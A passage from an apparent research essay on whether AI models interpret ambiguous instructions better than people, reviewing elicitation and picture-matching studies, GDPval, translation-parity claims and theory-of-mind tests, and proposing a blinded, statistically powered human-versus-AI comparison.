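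|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 48.0% |
| Person | Median model | 49.5% |
| Model | The same model (median) | about 25% |
| Model | Person | not tested |

When given the human conversations, the median model's accuracy almost doubled, and eight of the 14 models scored higher than the people had. This is good evidence that the models could use the information once someone had obtained it. On these products, the people's advantage came mostly from asking questions that drew out that information. The result doesn't mean that those eight models are better at inference, because about half the models would score higher by chance if models and people were equally good.

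The table is missing a row for people who read the models' conversations. If they also scored about 25%, the models had failed to obtain the information. If they scored 40%, the information was at least partly there, and people were better at using incomplete evidence. Swapping the conversations also doesn't show whether people asked better questions or just more of them. Researchers could test this by making models continue for as many turns as people did.

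Other studies suggest that models need better questions as well as more turns. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a game of twenty questions about what an object can be used for, models asked informative questions for about the first five turns, though these fell well short of the best possible ones. Later questions provided almost no new information, and asking more of them didn't raise the models' success rate.

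Qwen3.5-9B had a related problem on the vaguest requests in the shopping test. It became more certain over the conversation without becoming much more accurate. Its uncertainty fell by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed, but the two models found the right product at similarly low rates.

Clarifying conversations also help models find an object in a picture. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026), adding such a conversation to the original instruction raised the success rate of the model Qwen3-VL from 63.5% to 79.0%. The conversations helped much more when the wording was unclear than when the picture was hard to interpret.

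### Real users and a trained model

The people in the human study talked to a simulated user. To check whether it behaved like a real one, Dai and colleagues recruited other people to act as users. Each chose something they had bought on Amazon, and one of three models tried to identify it. The researchers then simulated a user for each product. Averaged over the three models, accuracy was 40.9% with real users and 42.0% with simulated ones, and conversations lasted about 13 and 12 turns, respectively.

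Results with simulated users can match those with real users on average and still be too low for a particular model. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 50.0% with real users and 36.5% with simulated ones, while Qwen3.5-397B's was 43.5% and 47.8%. With about 25 real users per model, these differences could be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 also earned a higher reward, the paper's combined score for ranking and brevity, with real users (1.15) than with simulated ones (0.98), a gap of more than two and a half standard errors.

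The check covers only part of the main test. The real users already knew what they had bought, so they could not show whether the simulator resembles someone who starts with only a vague wish. The scores also depend on how the simulated user's wish develops. When the researchers switched off this gradual development, GPT-5.4's reward rose from about 1.0 to 1.22.

The check also raises doubts about how the models behaved in the human comparison. GPT-5.4 took 10 to 12 turns with these users, but its published reward of 1.477 on the human study's dog treats implies an average of only about 1.2 turns, because it always ranked the right product first and so earned 1.5 minus 0.02 per turn. Both sets of requests were concrete, so vagueness doesn't explain the difference. If something else in the set-up made GPT-5.4 commit early, it may have had much less information than it could have obtained.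 That would still be a failure of elicitation, but changing the prompt or software might fix it.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations. On about 300 of the vaguest requests, which it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 19.6% after training on successful conversations. A separate version, trained by reinforcement learning to rank the right product highly, reached 23.6%. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect on confidence, reducing the share of conversations in which the model was wrong but relatively certain from 53% to 19%.

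On the five products from the human study, training made little difference to accuracy. The original model scored 26.6%, compared with 22.5% after training on examples and 27.5% after reinforcement learning. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should be safer to delegate to, but it still has to ask a question that resolves that uncertainty.

### Finding the right picture through conversation

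*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (Wang and Rambow, August 2026) varies how much information the delegate has to ask for. A *director* has a set of pictures and helps a *matcher* find the same ones among 12 to 18 candidates. The pictures show dogs, two sets of baskets, or tangrams (abstract figures made from simple shapes). The matcher is one of eight models. GPT-5.4 plays the director, using descriptions from earlier games between people.

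Each model played under four conditions. In the first, it received a full description and could not ask questions. In the second, it received the same description and could ask questions. In the third, it started with the least informative detail from the description and had to ask for the rest. In the fourth, it started with nothing and could ask only yes-or-no questions. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

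| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One vague detail, questions allowed | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 89.9% | 89.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1% | 69.4% | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 47.9% | 49.0% | 37.1% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8% | 50.5% | 44.0% | 23.9% |

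The people in the earlier games averaged about 97%. Even with each model scored only on its best condition for each set of pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.8 percentage points behind people and GPT-5.5 was 25.3 behind. Gemini matched people on one set of baskets, and no model beat them on any set.

Gemini's results are consistent with the transcript-swap results. It could usually identify the picture from a good description, and recovered well from a vague one, but did far worse when it had to rely entirely on yes-or-no questions. The models had up to ten turns, although in principle five such questions are enough to identify one of 18 pictures, because each can halve the remaining possibilities and 2⁵ is 32. The other models struggled even with a full description, so getting information through questions was only part of their difficulty. The finding that models infer as well as people from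 the same conversation may therefore hold for choosing products but not for matching pictures.

The human baseline overstates how well typical pairs do, because Wang and Rambow kept only games that had gone well. This selection makes sense for collecting clear descriptions, but it can raise the average considerably. For one set of baskets, the original pairs averaged 80% in their first round, and Wang and Rambow used only pairs who had scored at least 80%. If the original scores had been spread evenly from 60% to 100%, this selection alone would have raised the average to 90%. That 10-point increase is larger than Gemini's 8.3-point deficit on the same set.

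The earlier players also didn't play under the four conditions. Gemini's 40-point deficit in the yes-or-no condition therefore comes from comparing a severely restricted model with people who could talk freely, and Wang and Rambow advise caution about it. People might also do much worse if they could learn about an abstract figure only by asking questions such as whether it has a pointed top.

The director's descriptions may also have favoured people, because one person had produced them for another. Models generally did better with descriptions written by GPT-5.4. This resembles the difference between briefs written for colleagues and briefs written for AI. A fuller comparison would also test people on the AI's descriptions. Changing which model played the director mattered less. Replacing GPT-5.4 with a smaller Gemini model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points with full descriptions and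 3.5 points with vague ones, and the ranking of the matchers barely changed.

The models were often overconfident, particularly when they started with little information, and they changed an earlier choice in fewer than 2% of cases. *Recognizing Dialogue Ambiguity via Candidate Set Visual Grounding* (Inadumi, Lee and Yoshino, 2026) suggests a possible cause. When asked to list every object that fit the conversation so far, models tended to settle on a few candidates too early, and an assistant that has already ruled out the right reading has no reason to ask about it. Instructions written for the task partly corrected this early narrowing in the large models.

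More reasoning helped models mainly when they could ask questions. GPT-5.4 does no extended reasoning by default. Wang and Rambow found that a medium setting raised its accuracy on the tangrams from 52.4% to 60.7% when it had full descriptions and could ask questions, and raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 17.3% to 30.4%. The high setting added less than a point more for either model. When questions were not allowed, the medium setting added about two points. The shopping study ran its models at their lowest reasoning settings, so its results may understate how well those models could do in conversation.

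## Designing a comparison that could show superiority

No direct comparison so far has combined real principals, skilled human delegates, equal conditions and enough instructions to detect a modest difference. A test with all four is feasible, though expensive.

### Recording what the principal wants

The experimenter recruits people who already delegate work and collects ten ordinary instructions from each over a few weeks, as they come up. The experimenter specifies in advance which kinds of task count, so nobody can later drop the ones that went badly. Each delegator knows that either a person or an AI may do the work, which discourages her from tailoring her instructions to one kind of reader, as the professionals studied by Petridis and colleagues did.

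After the executive sends "Clear my Thursday afternoon so I can get to Leo's play", she fills in a short form that no delegate will see. For each meeting, she marks whether it should move or stay, or chooses "either is fine" or "I hadn't decided". She also estimates how long each possible mistake would take her to fix. She sends the message first and can't edit it afterwards, because listing the meetings on the form may make her want to mention them in the message.

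The experimenter seals the form. Of the five possible answer keys, this advance statement is the best for testing whether a delegate understood the person giving the instruction. Her later approval is a separate score. The form should also record how serious she thinks each mistake would be, since she might rate a mistake about the board call differently after a director has complained about it.

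### Giving both sides the same work

Both sides work only in identical copies of the executive's calendar, mail and files, so the supplier doesn't get two conflicting messages. The human delegates are trained assistants who are new to her, because they are the closest match to a model that has just received the same material. The experimenter randomly assigns each instruction to an assistant and uses one fixed version of the model throughout.

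The comparison has two stages. In the first, a human assistant and the model each submit a plan without asking questions, which tests how well they infer what the executive wants from the same text. In the second, one of them, chosen at random, may question the executive by text and submit a new plan. Only one may do so because whoever questioned her second would benefit from the first conversation. Guessing first might change what they ask, so the experimenter should skip the first stage for some instructions and check whether the questions differ.

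Replying within two seconds would reveal that an assistant is a model. The software can delay the model's replies until a person would typically have answered, and record the real response times separately.

### Judging the results blind

*GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), provides a good method for the judging. It compared AI systems with professionals from 44 occupations who had 14 years' experience on average. On 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation saw the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, and ranked the work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best AI model tested was Claude Opus 4.1, since replaced by newer models, which matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time.

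Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, with a tie against a win or loss counting as half an agreement. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. These figures are less impressive than they look, because two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and each expert independently found it with probability *a*, then

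a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

which gives a ≈ 0.82. A majority of three such experts would be right about 92% of the time. Using several judges is therefore worthwhile for questions of quality, such as whether a letter is well written. But extra judges can't establish what the executive meant, so in this test she judges the plans herself.

GDPval barely tests ambiguous instructions, because expert graders rated 89% of its tasks as well specified. The professionals who wrote the tasks, based on their own jobs, also supplied the human work, so they apparently didn't have to interpret a stranger's request. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the short prompts and struggled to work out the context.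 The researchers tested only GPT-5 on them, so the experiment doesn't show how professionals would have done.

The blinding in GDPval was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. In the new test, the executive could see both plans in a standard layout that lists what the delegate moved, whom the delegate told, and the text of each message. Rewriting the messages would hide more of the style, but she is entitled to judge the tone of a message to her supplier.

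A simpler check is to ask her, after she has judged the plans, which one she thinks the AI produced. If principals guess correctly about half the time, the blinding worked. If they guess correctly 80% of the time, their approval may partly reflect their opinion of AI, though the score against the sealed form is unaffected. She should give her verdict before Thursday, so that a board call that overruns can't influence it.

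### Separating questions from interpretation

When delegates may ask questions, their final scores can differ because they asked different questions or because they interpreted the answers differently. Dai and colleagues gave models people's conversations but didn't give people the models' conversations. The new test does both. After each conversation, a human assistant and a fresh run of the model read the transcript and choose a plan. Neither has taken part in the conversation, because a person who asked the questions may remember an impression that the transcript doesn't record.

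The results might look like this, as percentages of plans that match the sealed form:

| Who asked the questions | A person interprets | The model interprets |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 82 | 80 |
| The model | 70 | 72 |

Having a person ask the questions adds 12 points when a person interprets the answers and 8 when the model does, an average of 10. Having a person interpret the answers adds 2 points for human conversations and subtracts 2 for the model's, an average of zero. In this example, people's whole advantage comes from asking the questions. Without the result of 70, an experimenter would have split the 10-point gap between 82 and 72 into 8 points for asking and 2 for interpreting, and concluded that people were slightly better at both.

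In medicine, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) filled three of the four cells. An AI system, AMIE, and 20 primary care doctors interviewed actors playing patients in 159 scenarios. The study was double-blind and randomised the order of the interviews, and specialist physicians rated the results. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether it worked from its own conversations or theirs, and its accuracy was about the same in both cases. This suggests that AMIE was about as good as the doctors at obtaining information and better at interpreting it. In the shopping study by Dai and colleagues, by contrast, people were better at asking questions.

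Tu and colleagues didn't ask doctors to diagnose from AMIE's conversations, so we can't tell whether AMIE's questions would have helped them. The doctors were also unused to consulting by text, while Google had built AMIE for this kind of conversation. And diagnosing a patient is different from working out what someone wants. But the study shows that a randomised, blind comparison with live questioning is practical.

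### Counting mistakes and the principal's time

One delegate can be right more often than another and still waste more of the executive's time. Huang and colleagues include the burden of questions in their scores. The new test can include the total minutes the executive spends answering questions, checking the work and fixing mistakes.

GDPval shows how much checking matters. Its professionals needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert would redo the work whenever the model's version wasn't better than the human one, which happened 61% of the time. The expected time is then

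109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 355 minutes

plus a few minutes for the model to run, so using GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes. When other experts re-examined work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

Such mistakes can reverse a ranking. In the example below, the executive loses an hour to a minor mistake, ten hours to a mistake about the board, and five minutes to a question. Both plans take her equally long to check.

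| Per 100 instructions | Assistant | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 85 | 90 |
| Minor mistakes | 14 | 7 |
| Mistakes about the board | 1 | 3 |
| Questions | 40 | 20 |
| Total cost in minutes | 1,640 | 2,320 |

The AI is right more often and asks half as many questions, but she loses 41% more time with it because it makes two more mistakes about the board. The report should give both accuracy and time lost, because accuracy alone would lead an experimenter to recommend the AI, and time lost alone would hide that the AI usually understands her better.

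### How many instructions the test needs

Say the experimenter wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points when delegates are right about 70% of the time. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent judgements needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the accuracy and d the difference. With p = 0.70 and d = 0.05, this gives 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0025, or about 1,300. The human study by Dai and colleagues, in which the gap between people and the best model had a standard error of about 9.3 points, could reliably have detected only a difference of about 26 points.

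Ten instructions from one executive are not independent, because she may write all of them vaguely. If results for the same principal have a correlation of 0.1, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

to about 2,500 per side, or 250 principals with ten instructions each. Ignoring this kind of grouping can make a result look far too precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for it tripled the standard error on one reading test, which asks many questions about each passage.

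Miller also recommends giving both sides the same instructions and analysing the difference in their scores on each one, which reduces the number of instructions needed. An unclear message lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. If the two sides' scores on the same instruction have a correlation of 0.3, the number of instructions falls by 30%, to about 920. Differences for the same principal will still be somewhat correlated, since one principal's style may suit people and another's may suit the AI. If that correlation is 0.05, the test needs about 1,340 instructions from 134 principals. This reduction applies to the plans made without questions. In the second stage, only one delegate questions the executive about each instruction, so that comparison needs more instructions.

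The comparison also needs enough human assistants. Detecting a 5-point difference requires a standard error of no more than about 1.8 points. If assistants' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points, testing only nine assistants gives a standard error of 2 points from that variation alone, however many instructions they complete. Testing 90 reduces this to about 0.6 points.

The model also varies, but only from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for analysing such tests, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging the model's scores over several runs on each instruction reduces this noise, but doesn't make up for having too few instructions.

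Comparing time lost takes a larger sample than comparing accuracy, because a few mistakes that waste a lot of time dominate the total, and a difference between one and three board mistakes in 100 could easily be luck. With the rates in the example above, detecting the difference of 6.8 minutes per instruction would take about 2,500 independent instructions per side, before allowing for grouping.

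### Superior, or merely no worse

The experimenter must also decide beforehand how large a lead counts. A *superiority margin* is the amount by which the AI must beat the human baseline. It can be zero, but an executive who would have to change how she works might want a lead of at least 2 points. A *non-inferiority margin* is the largest deficit she would tolerate in exchange for a benefit such as a lower price. The AI passes the superiority test if the whole confidence interval for its lead is above the superiority margin, and the non-inferiority test if the whole interval is above the negative of the non-inferiority margin.

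With the planned sample, a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the result. For a superiority margin of 2 points and a non-inferiority margin of 3, possible results include:

| AI's lead | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | +2.5 to +9.5 | Superior by the required margin |
| +4 | +0.5 to +7.5 | Better, but perhaps by less than the margin |
| +1 | −2.5 to +4.5 | Not inferior; superiority not shown |
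| −1 | −4.5 to +2.5 | Neither shown |

If the experimenter chose the margin (how far the AI can trail human assistants and still pass) after seeing the data, an AI with a 1-point lead could be advertised as "at least as good as a human assistant". Fixing the margin beforehand prevents this, but its size also needs to be justified, because a 10-point margin could let an AI pass even if it was clearly worse than the assistants.

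A stricter requirement means testing more instructions. If the AI's true lead is 5 points and the margin is 2, the test must detect the 3 points above the margin rather than the full 5, which requires (5/3)², or about 2.8 times, as many instructions for the same power.

Random scoring errors pull the two sides' scores together, which makes superiority harder to show but non-inferiority easier. If 18% of the marks were wrong at random, a true deficit of 4 points would be measured as about 2.6, which is inside the 3-point non-inferiority margin. A claim that an AI is no worse than people therefore needs especially good evidence that the scoring was accurate.

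### When nobody can ask the principal

If researchers use old messages whose writers they can't reach, they won't know the intended readings. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a method for showing that a model beats the average person in this situation, using only how often annotators agree with one another and how often the model agrees with their combined answer.

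The agreement between annotators limits how accurate they can be. If two people are each right with probability *q*, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right at least q² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so q can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. For K annotators, the limit is

average human accuracy ≤ √[(1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(i and j agree)]

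The sum includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves, which makes the limit looser for small groups.

For the model, the method gives a minimum:

model accuracy ≥ P(model agrees with the annotators' combined answer)

This also requires assuming that, when the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to choose the right reading than any particular wrong one. If the model's minimum is higher than the people's maximum, the model is better than the average annotator.

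If any two of five annotators agree on 64% of instructions, five of the 25 terms in the sum equal 1 and the other twenty equal 0.64. Their average is 0.712, whose square root is 0.844, so the annotators are right at most 84.4% of the time. A model that matches their majority on 88% of instructions must therefore beat them by at least 3.6 points. These rates are estimates, and the paper gives a formula for how confident to be in the result. The confidence score is about 33% with 1,000 instructions and about 99% with 5,000.

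Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten people looked at 100 images and identified the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. They then applied the method to a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A 2020 model, SemBERT, agreed with the combined human answer 91.9% of the time, while the limit for people was 90.4%. Xu and colleagues give this result a confidence score above 99.9%, but they calculated the score from a lower, approximate limit of 87.9%, which leaves out each person's agreement with themselves. With the limit of 90.4%, the same formula gives about 71%. ChaosNLI also found that people often disagree on this kind of task, so many items may have no single right answer.

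A more serious problem is that people may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Suppose 101 annotators each read 100 instructions that have two possible readings. On 70 of the instructions, each annotator has a 95% chance of choosing the intended reading. The other 30 are misleading, and the chance falls to 40%. The annotators are right 78.5% of the time on average, and any two of them agree about 79% of the time, so the method gives an upper limit of 89% for their accuracy.

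A model that always chooses the most common reading will agree with the majority about 99% of the time. The method then gives it a lead of at least 10 points over people, when it is actually right on only 70 instructions and trails them by 8.5 points. The limit on human accuracy is correct, but the assumption about the model fails because the model misreads every instruction that the majority misreads. Counting colours is unlikely to reveal this weakness because people who miscount rarely all make the same mistake.

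Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true answers to check the assumptions. For instructions, these would be principals' sealed statements of what they meant, which are useful where the majority reading turns out to be wrong. If the majority misread 30% of 300 instructions, the experimenter would have 90 cases to test whether the model recovers the intended reading or repeats the common mistake. Even a sound certificate would only compare the model with the average annotator, so one based on a group of strangers couldn't show that the model beats trained assistants.

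### What the 2026 trial guidelines add

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that give some people access to AI and measure the effect on their work. Although the guidelines weren't designed for comparing AI with people, most of them apply. Researchers should register their plan publicly before they start and choose one primary outcome, which would stop them from switching between accuracy and cost after seeing which favoured the AI. They should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing. The abstract should state whether the trial tests superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, or is exploratory.

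When people grade the work, the guidelines call for blinded graders who have no other part in the study, work shown in random order without identifying data, and a minimum agreement between graders. The guidelines give the example of a reliability above 0.70 on a statistic such as the intraclass correlation, which is stricter than 70% raw agreement. GDPval's 71% raw agreement would be about 0.42 after correction for chance if wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties.

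For a new claim about the effects of AI, the guidelines also set the significance threshold at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This multiplies the required sample by about 1.7, so the comparison without questions would need roughly 2,270 instructions from 227 principals. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. An experimenter with 134 principals shouldn't claim the exception for large trials by counting instructions as people.

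When researchers have no earlier results to go on, the guidelines suggest planning to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At 70% accuracy, that is a difference of 14 to 18 percentage points, so a test planned this way would be too small and would probably miss a 5-point lead.

The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and that AI usually changes before a trial is finished. A comparison with over a hundred principals might take a year, by which time a newer model would be available. The experimenter can partly solve this by keeping the instructions, files and sealed forms private. A new model could then attempt the no-questions stage within days and be compared with the existing human scores. The stage with questions would need the principals again, and by then some events relevant to their instructions, such as Leo's play,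 would be over.

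## How claims of superhuman understanding go wrong

A sound comparison can still lead to a misleading headline. Suppose a model picks the intended reading of 85% of 1,000 written instructions, and people recruited online pick it for 78%. The company that makes the model announces that its AI "understands instructions better than people". An executive reads this, turns off her AI assistant's clarifying questions and stops checking its plans. The experiment showed only that the model did better on average than one group of strangers on one test. The company generalized that result to all instructions and all people. The executive then assumed that the AI is reliable, and that guessing her wishes well entitles it to act on them.

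### Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation

Machine translation is a well-documented case because other researchers judged the same translations again under different conditions. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested Microsoft's systems on sentences from news stories. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence and one translation, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. The best system averaged 69.0, and a professional human translation averaged 68.5.

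Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. A system can meet this definition because the test is too small to detect a difference, which was also a problem in the Tomcat study. On each of three further samples of sentences, the professional translation scored higher than all three of Microsoft's systems, but the differences were not statistically significant, so each sample counted as parity. The researchers had not set a non-inferiority margin.

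The claim became broader as Microsoft publicised it. In the paper, the researchers said the result would not necessarily hold for other languages or subjects. In a long news article, Microsoft limited the claim to sentences from news stories, and one of the team's managers called the conditions a "best-case situation" for data. Microsoft's *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), a short post on the company's translation blog, opens by announcing a system that can translate from Chinese to English "with the same accuracy as a human". It mentions news stories only when it explains how the researchers checked the result.

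In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated the same translations, changing the raters, the context and the texts. They first had two professional translators and three language-technology researchers rank translations of 299 sentences. The professionals ranked the human translations significantly higher than Microsoft's, but the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference.

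To test whether context mattered, researchers asked professional translators whether the machine or human translation was more accurate. Judging single sentences, the translators preferred the machine in 49.5% of cases and the human in 41.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging whole articles, they preferred the human by 52.0% to 37.0%. In one article, the machine called a festival "Ullambana" in one sentence and "Python" in the next, an inconsistency that a judge who sees only the second sentence can hardly notice. Excluding ties, the human version's share of preferences rose from 46% for sentences to 58% for articles. That increase is about 2.5 standard errors if the judgements are independent, though they weren't entirely, because two translators judged each text.

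Half of the Chinese sentences in the test were translations from English. The machine scored slightly higher than the human on these, though not significantly. The human scored significantly higher on the sentences originally written in Chinese. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate.

Each of these changes has an equivalent in a test of assistants. Crowd workers may accept a plan that an experienced secretary would recognize as wrong. A plan for Thursday can look sensible on its own but contradict what the assistant told the supplier on Tuesday. Instructions that one language model wrote for a test may be easier for another model to interpret than the ones an executive types between meetings.

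The re-evaluation was small, with one to five raters per experiment, and covered only news translated from Chinese to English. But larger evaluations soon supported its conclusion. At WMT, the field's annual conference, an English-to-Czech system significantly outscored the human translation in 2018, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. Läubli and colleagues report that in 2019, when the organisers used only original texts and showed raters the surrounding document, the human translation scored significantly higher than the same system. The 2019 conference also produced new claims for other systems, which *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined.

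### From one test to an ability

"Understanding what people want" is a much broader and less clearly defined task than translation, so a researcher who uses a test score as evidence of it must show that the test measures that ability. Psychologists call the degree to which a test does this its *construct validity*.

A claim that a model beats people needs both a human baseline and a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. If these two practices were unrelated, only about 5% of the papers would have both. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested,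 and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity.

The experts' judgements were somewhat uncertain. Two experts independently reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies published outside conferences. Even so, an error of a few points in these percentages would not change the overall conclusion.

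The review recommends measuring the parts of a composite ability separately. For ambiguous instructions, that means separate scores for inference, elicitation and commitment. The review also recommends comparing a benchmark with existing tests of similar abilities. If a new test measures how well models infer unstated wishes, its scores should correlate with scores on *Implicit Intelligence* (*convergent validity*) and much less with scores on a word-counting test (*discriminant validity*). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 benchmarks.

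Tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and intend, show why such checks matter. Strachan and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans*, gave a set of psychological tests to several models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 scored above people on recognising irony and on hints, where a character makes an indirect request and the reader must say what the character wants. An assistant has a similar task when the executive remarks that she always seems to arrive at the theatre out of breath, because she may be asking for an earlier car.

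LLaMA2 appeared to be superhuman on another test in the set, which involved recognising a *faux pas*, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. It outscored people, while GPT-4 did badly. The researchers then varied the stories so that in some of them the speaker probably did know. LLaMA2's lead turned out to be illusory, possibly because the model tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story. GPT-4 had made the right inference but had not committed to an answer, so its original score was too low.

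Small changes to a test can also expose a memorised pattern. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, used a standard story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Someone who sees only the label should expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that the person would believe it held chocolate.

All these models are long out of date, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. Newer models may well pass the tests on both the original and altered stories. But being able to explain a hint in a story doesn't show that a model will act well on one. In the Tomcat study, which did test action, GPT-4o matched people only when given extra examples.

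### From an average to reliability

A model can have a high average score even if its answer to the same question changes between attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks. But when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

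If an assistant reads each instruction correctly with a probability of 97% and its errors are independent, an executive who sends it 20 instructions a day will have a day without a misreading only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). Errors that always fall on the same kind of message are easier to manage, because the executive can learn to check those messages. If the assistant understands "clear my afternoon" on Monday but misreads it on Thursday, she can't learn from experience which messages to check.

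The exam tests elementary skills, not how often models misread instructions, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, which an assistant that handles mail and calendars rarely needs. The researchers also discarded every starting prompt that all five models got right on all four tries. This removed easy tasks, so the 86% is not an estimate of everyday reliability.

People are inconsistent too, so a model that misses one instruction in seven may still be more reliable than a tired secretary. To find out, an experimenter would have to give people the same repeats and variants. This is difficult because people remember their earlier answers, but the experimenter could spread the variants over several weeks and mix them with other work.

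### Misunderstandings in ordinary use

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside the laboratory. It analyses 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, a language model labelled each conversation, and the Stanford researchers saw only grouped results.

*Friction*, defined as anything that slows users' progress towards their goals, occurred in 49.7% of the conversations. In 42.0% of those cases, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 18.8%, the user's omission alone caused the friction. Together, these cases make up about 30% of all conversations, so underspecified requests often cause friction even with a recent model.

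The researchers' definition of friction covers factual errors, tasks the model can't do and rounds of clarification as well as misunderstandings, so the study doesn't show that AI misunderstands half of what people ask. An assistant that asks a useful question about the board call could add to the total. The study also has no human comparison, and an executive's exchanges with a new secretary might contain just as much friction. Some misunderstandings may also go uncounted, because a user who never notices that the model has misread a request may show no sign of friction.

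The labels are also less certain than the sample size suggests. To develop each label, the researchers compared a model's judgements with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. The judgements matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers revised the model's instructions until all ten matched. Agreement on examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. Even if the model labelled ten new conversations correctly, a true accuracy of 75% would still be quite possible.

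Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations that had friction. Outcomes were productive in 61.8% of cases where users directly repaired a misunderstanding, and in 81.5% where they challenged the model's reasoning. These figures don't prove that the challenges caused the better outcomes, since people may challenge a model mainly when they know the subject. But if challenges do help, it is risky to stop checking, and a user who believes that the AI understands better than people do has less reason to challenge it.

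### From guessing wishes to acting on them

An exaggerated claim first does harm when it leads to an assistant no longer asking questions. If a mistake wastes an hour and a question takes five minutes, as before, asking saves time on average when the assistant's accuracy is below about 92%. Suppose a developer reads that a model is 97% accurate and switches off its questions, but its true accuracy on this executive's messages is 86%. Each unasked question saves her five minutes but loses her an average of 8.4 minutes through mistakes.

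Checking suffers in the same way. Suppose she needs three minutes to read a plan, and reading it catches 80% of the mistakes, each of which would cost her an hour. Checking pays if the error rate is above

3 / (0.8 × 60) = 6.25%

If she believes the error rate is 3%, she will stop checking. If it is really 14%, she will lose a net 3.7 minutes per plan by stopping, or about 74 minutes over a day of 20 plans. For plans that involve the board, where a mistake wastes ten hours, she should check even at an error rate of 1%.

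People seem to treat important work differently, but it is unclear whether they check it more. Shao and colleagues found that users copied the model's output unchanged in 21% of the least important tasks and 13% of the most important. But users reworked the output less often in the most important tasks than in the tier below (52% against 60%), and asked for explanations more often. The researchers interpret this in one place as closer scrutiny before relying on the answer, and in another as a possible weakening of human oversight. Labels for groups of conversations can't show which interpretation is right, because a user who asks for an explanation may be testing the answer or preparing to accept it.

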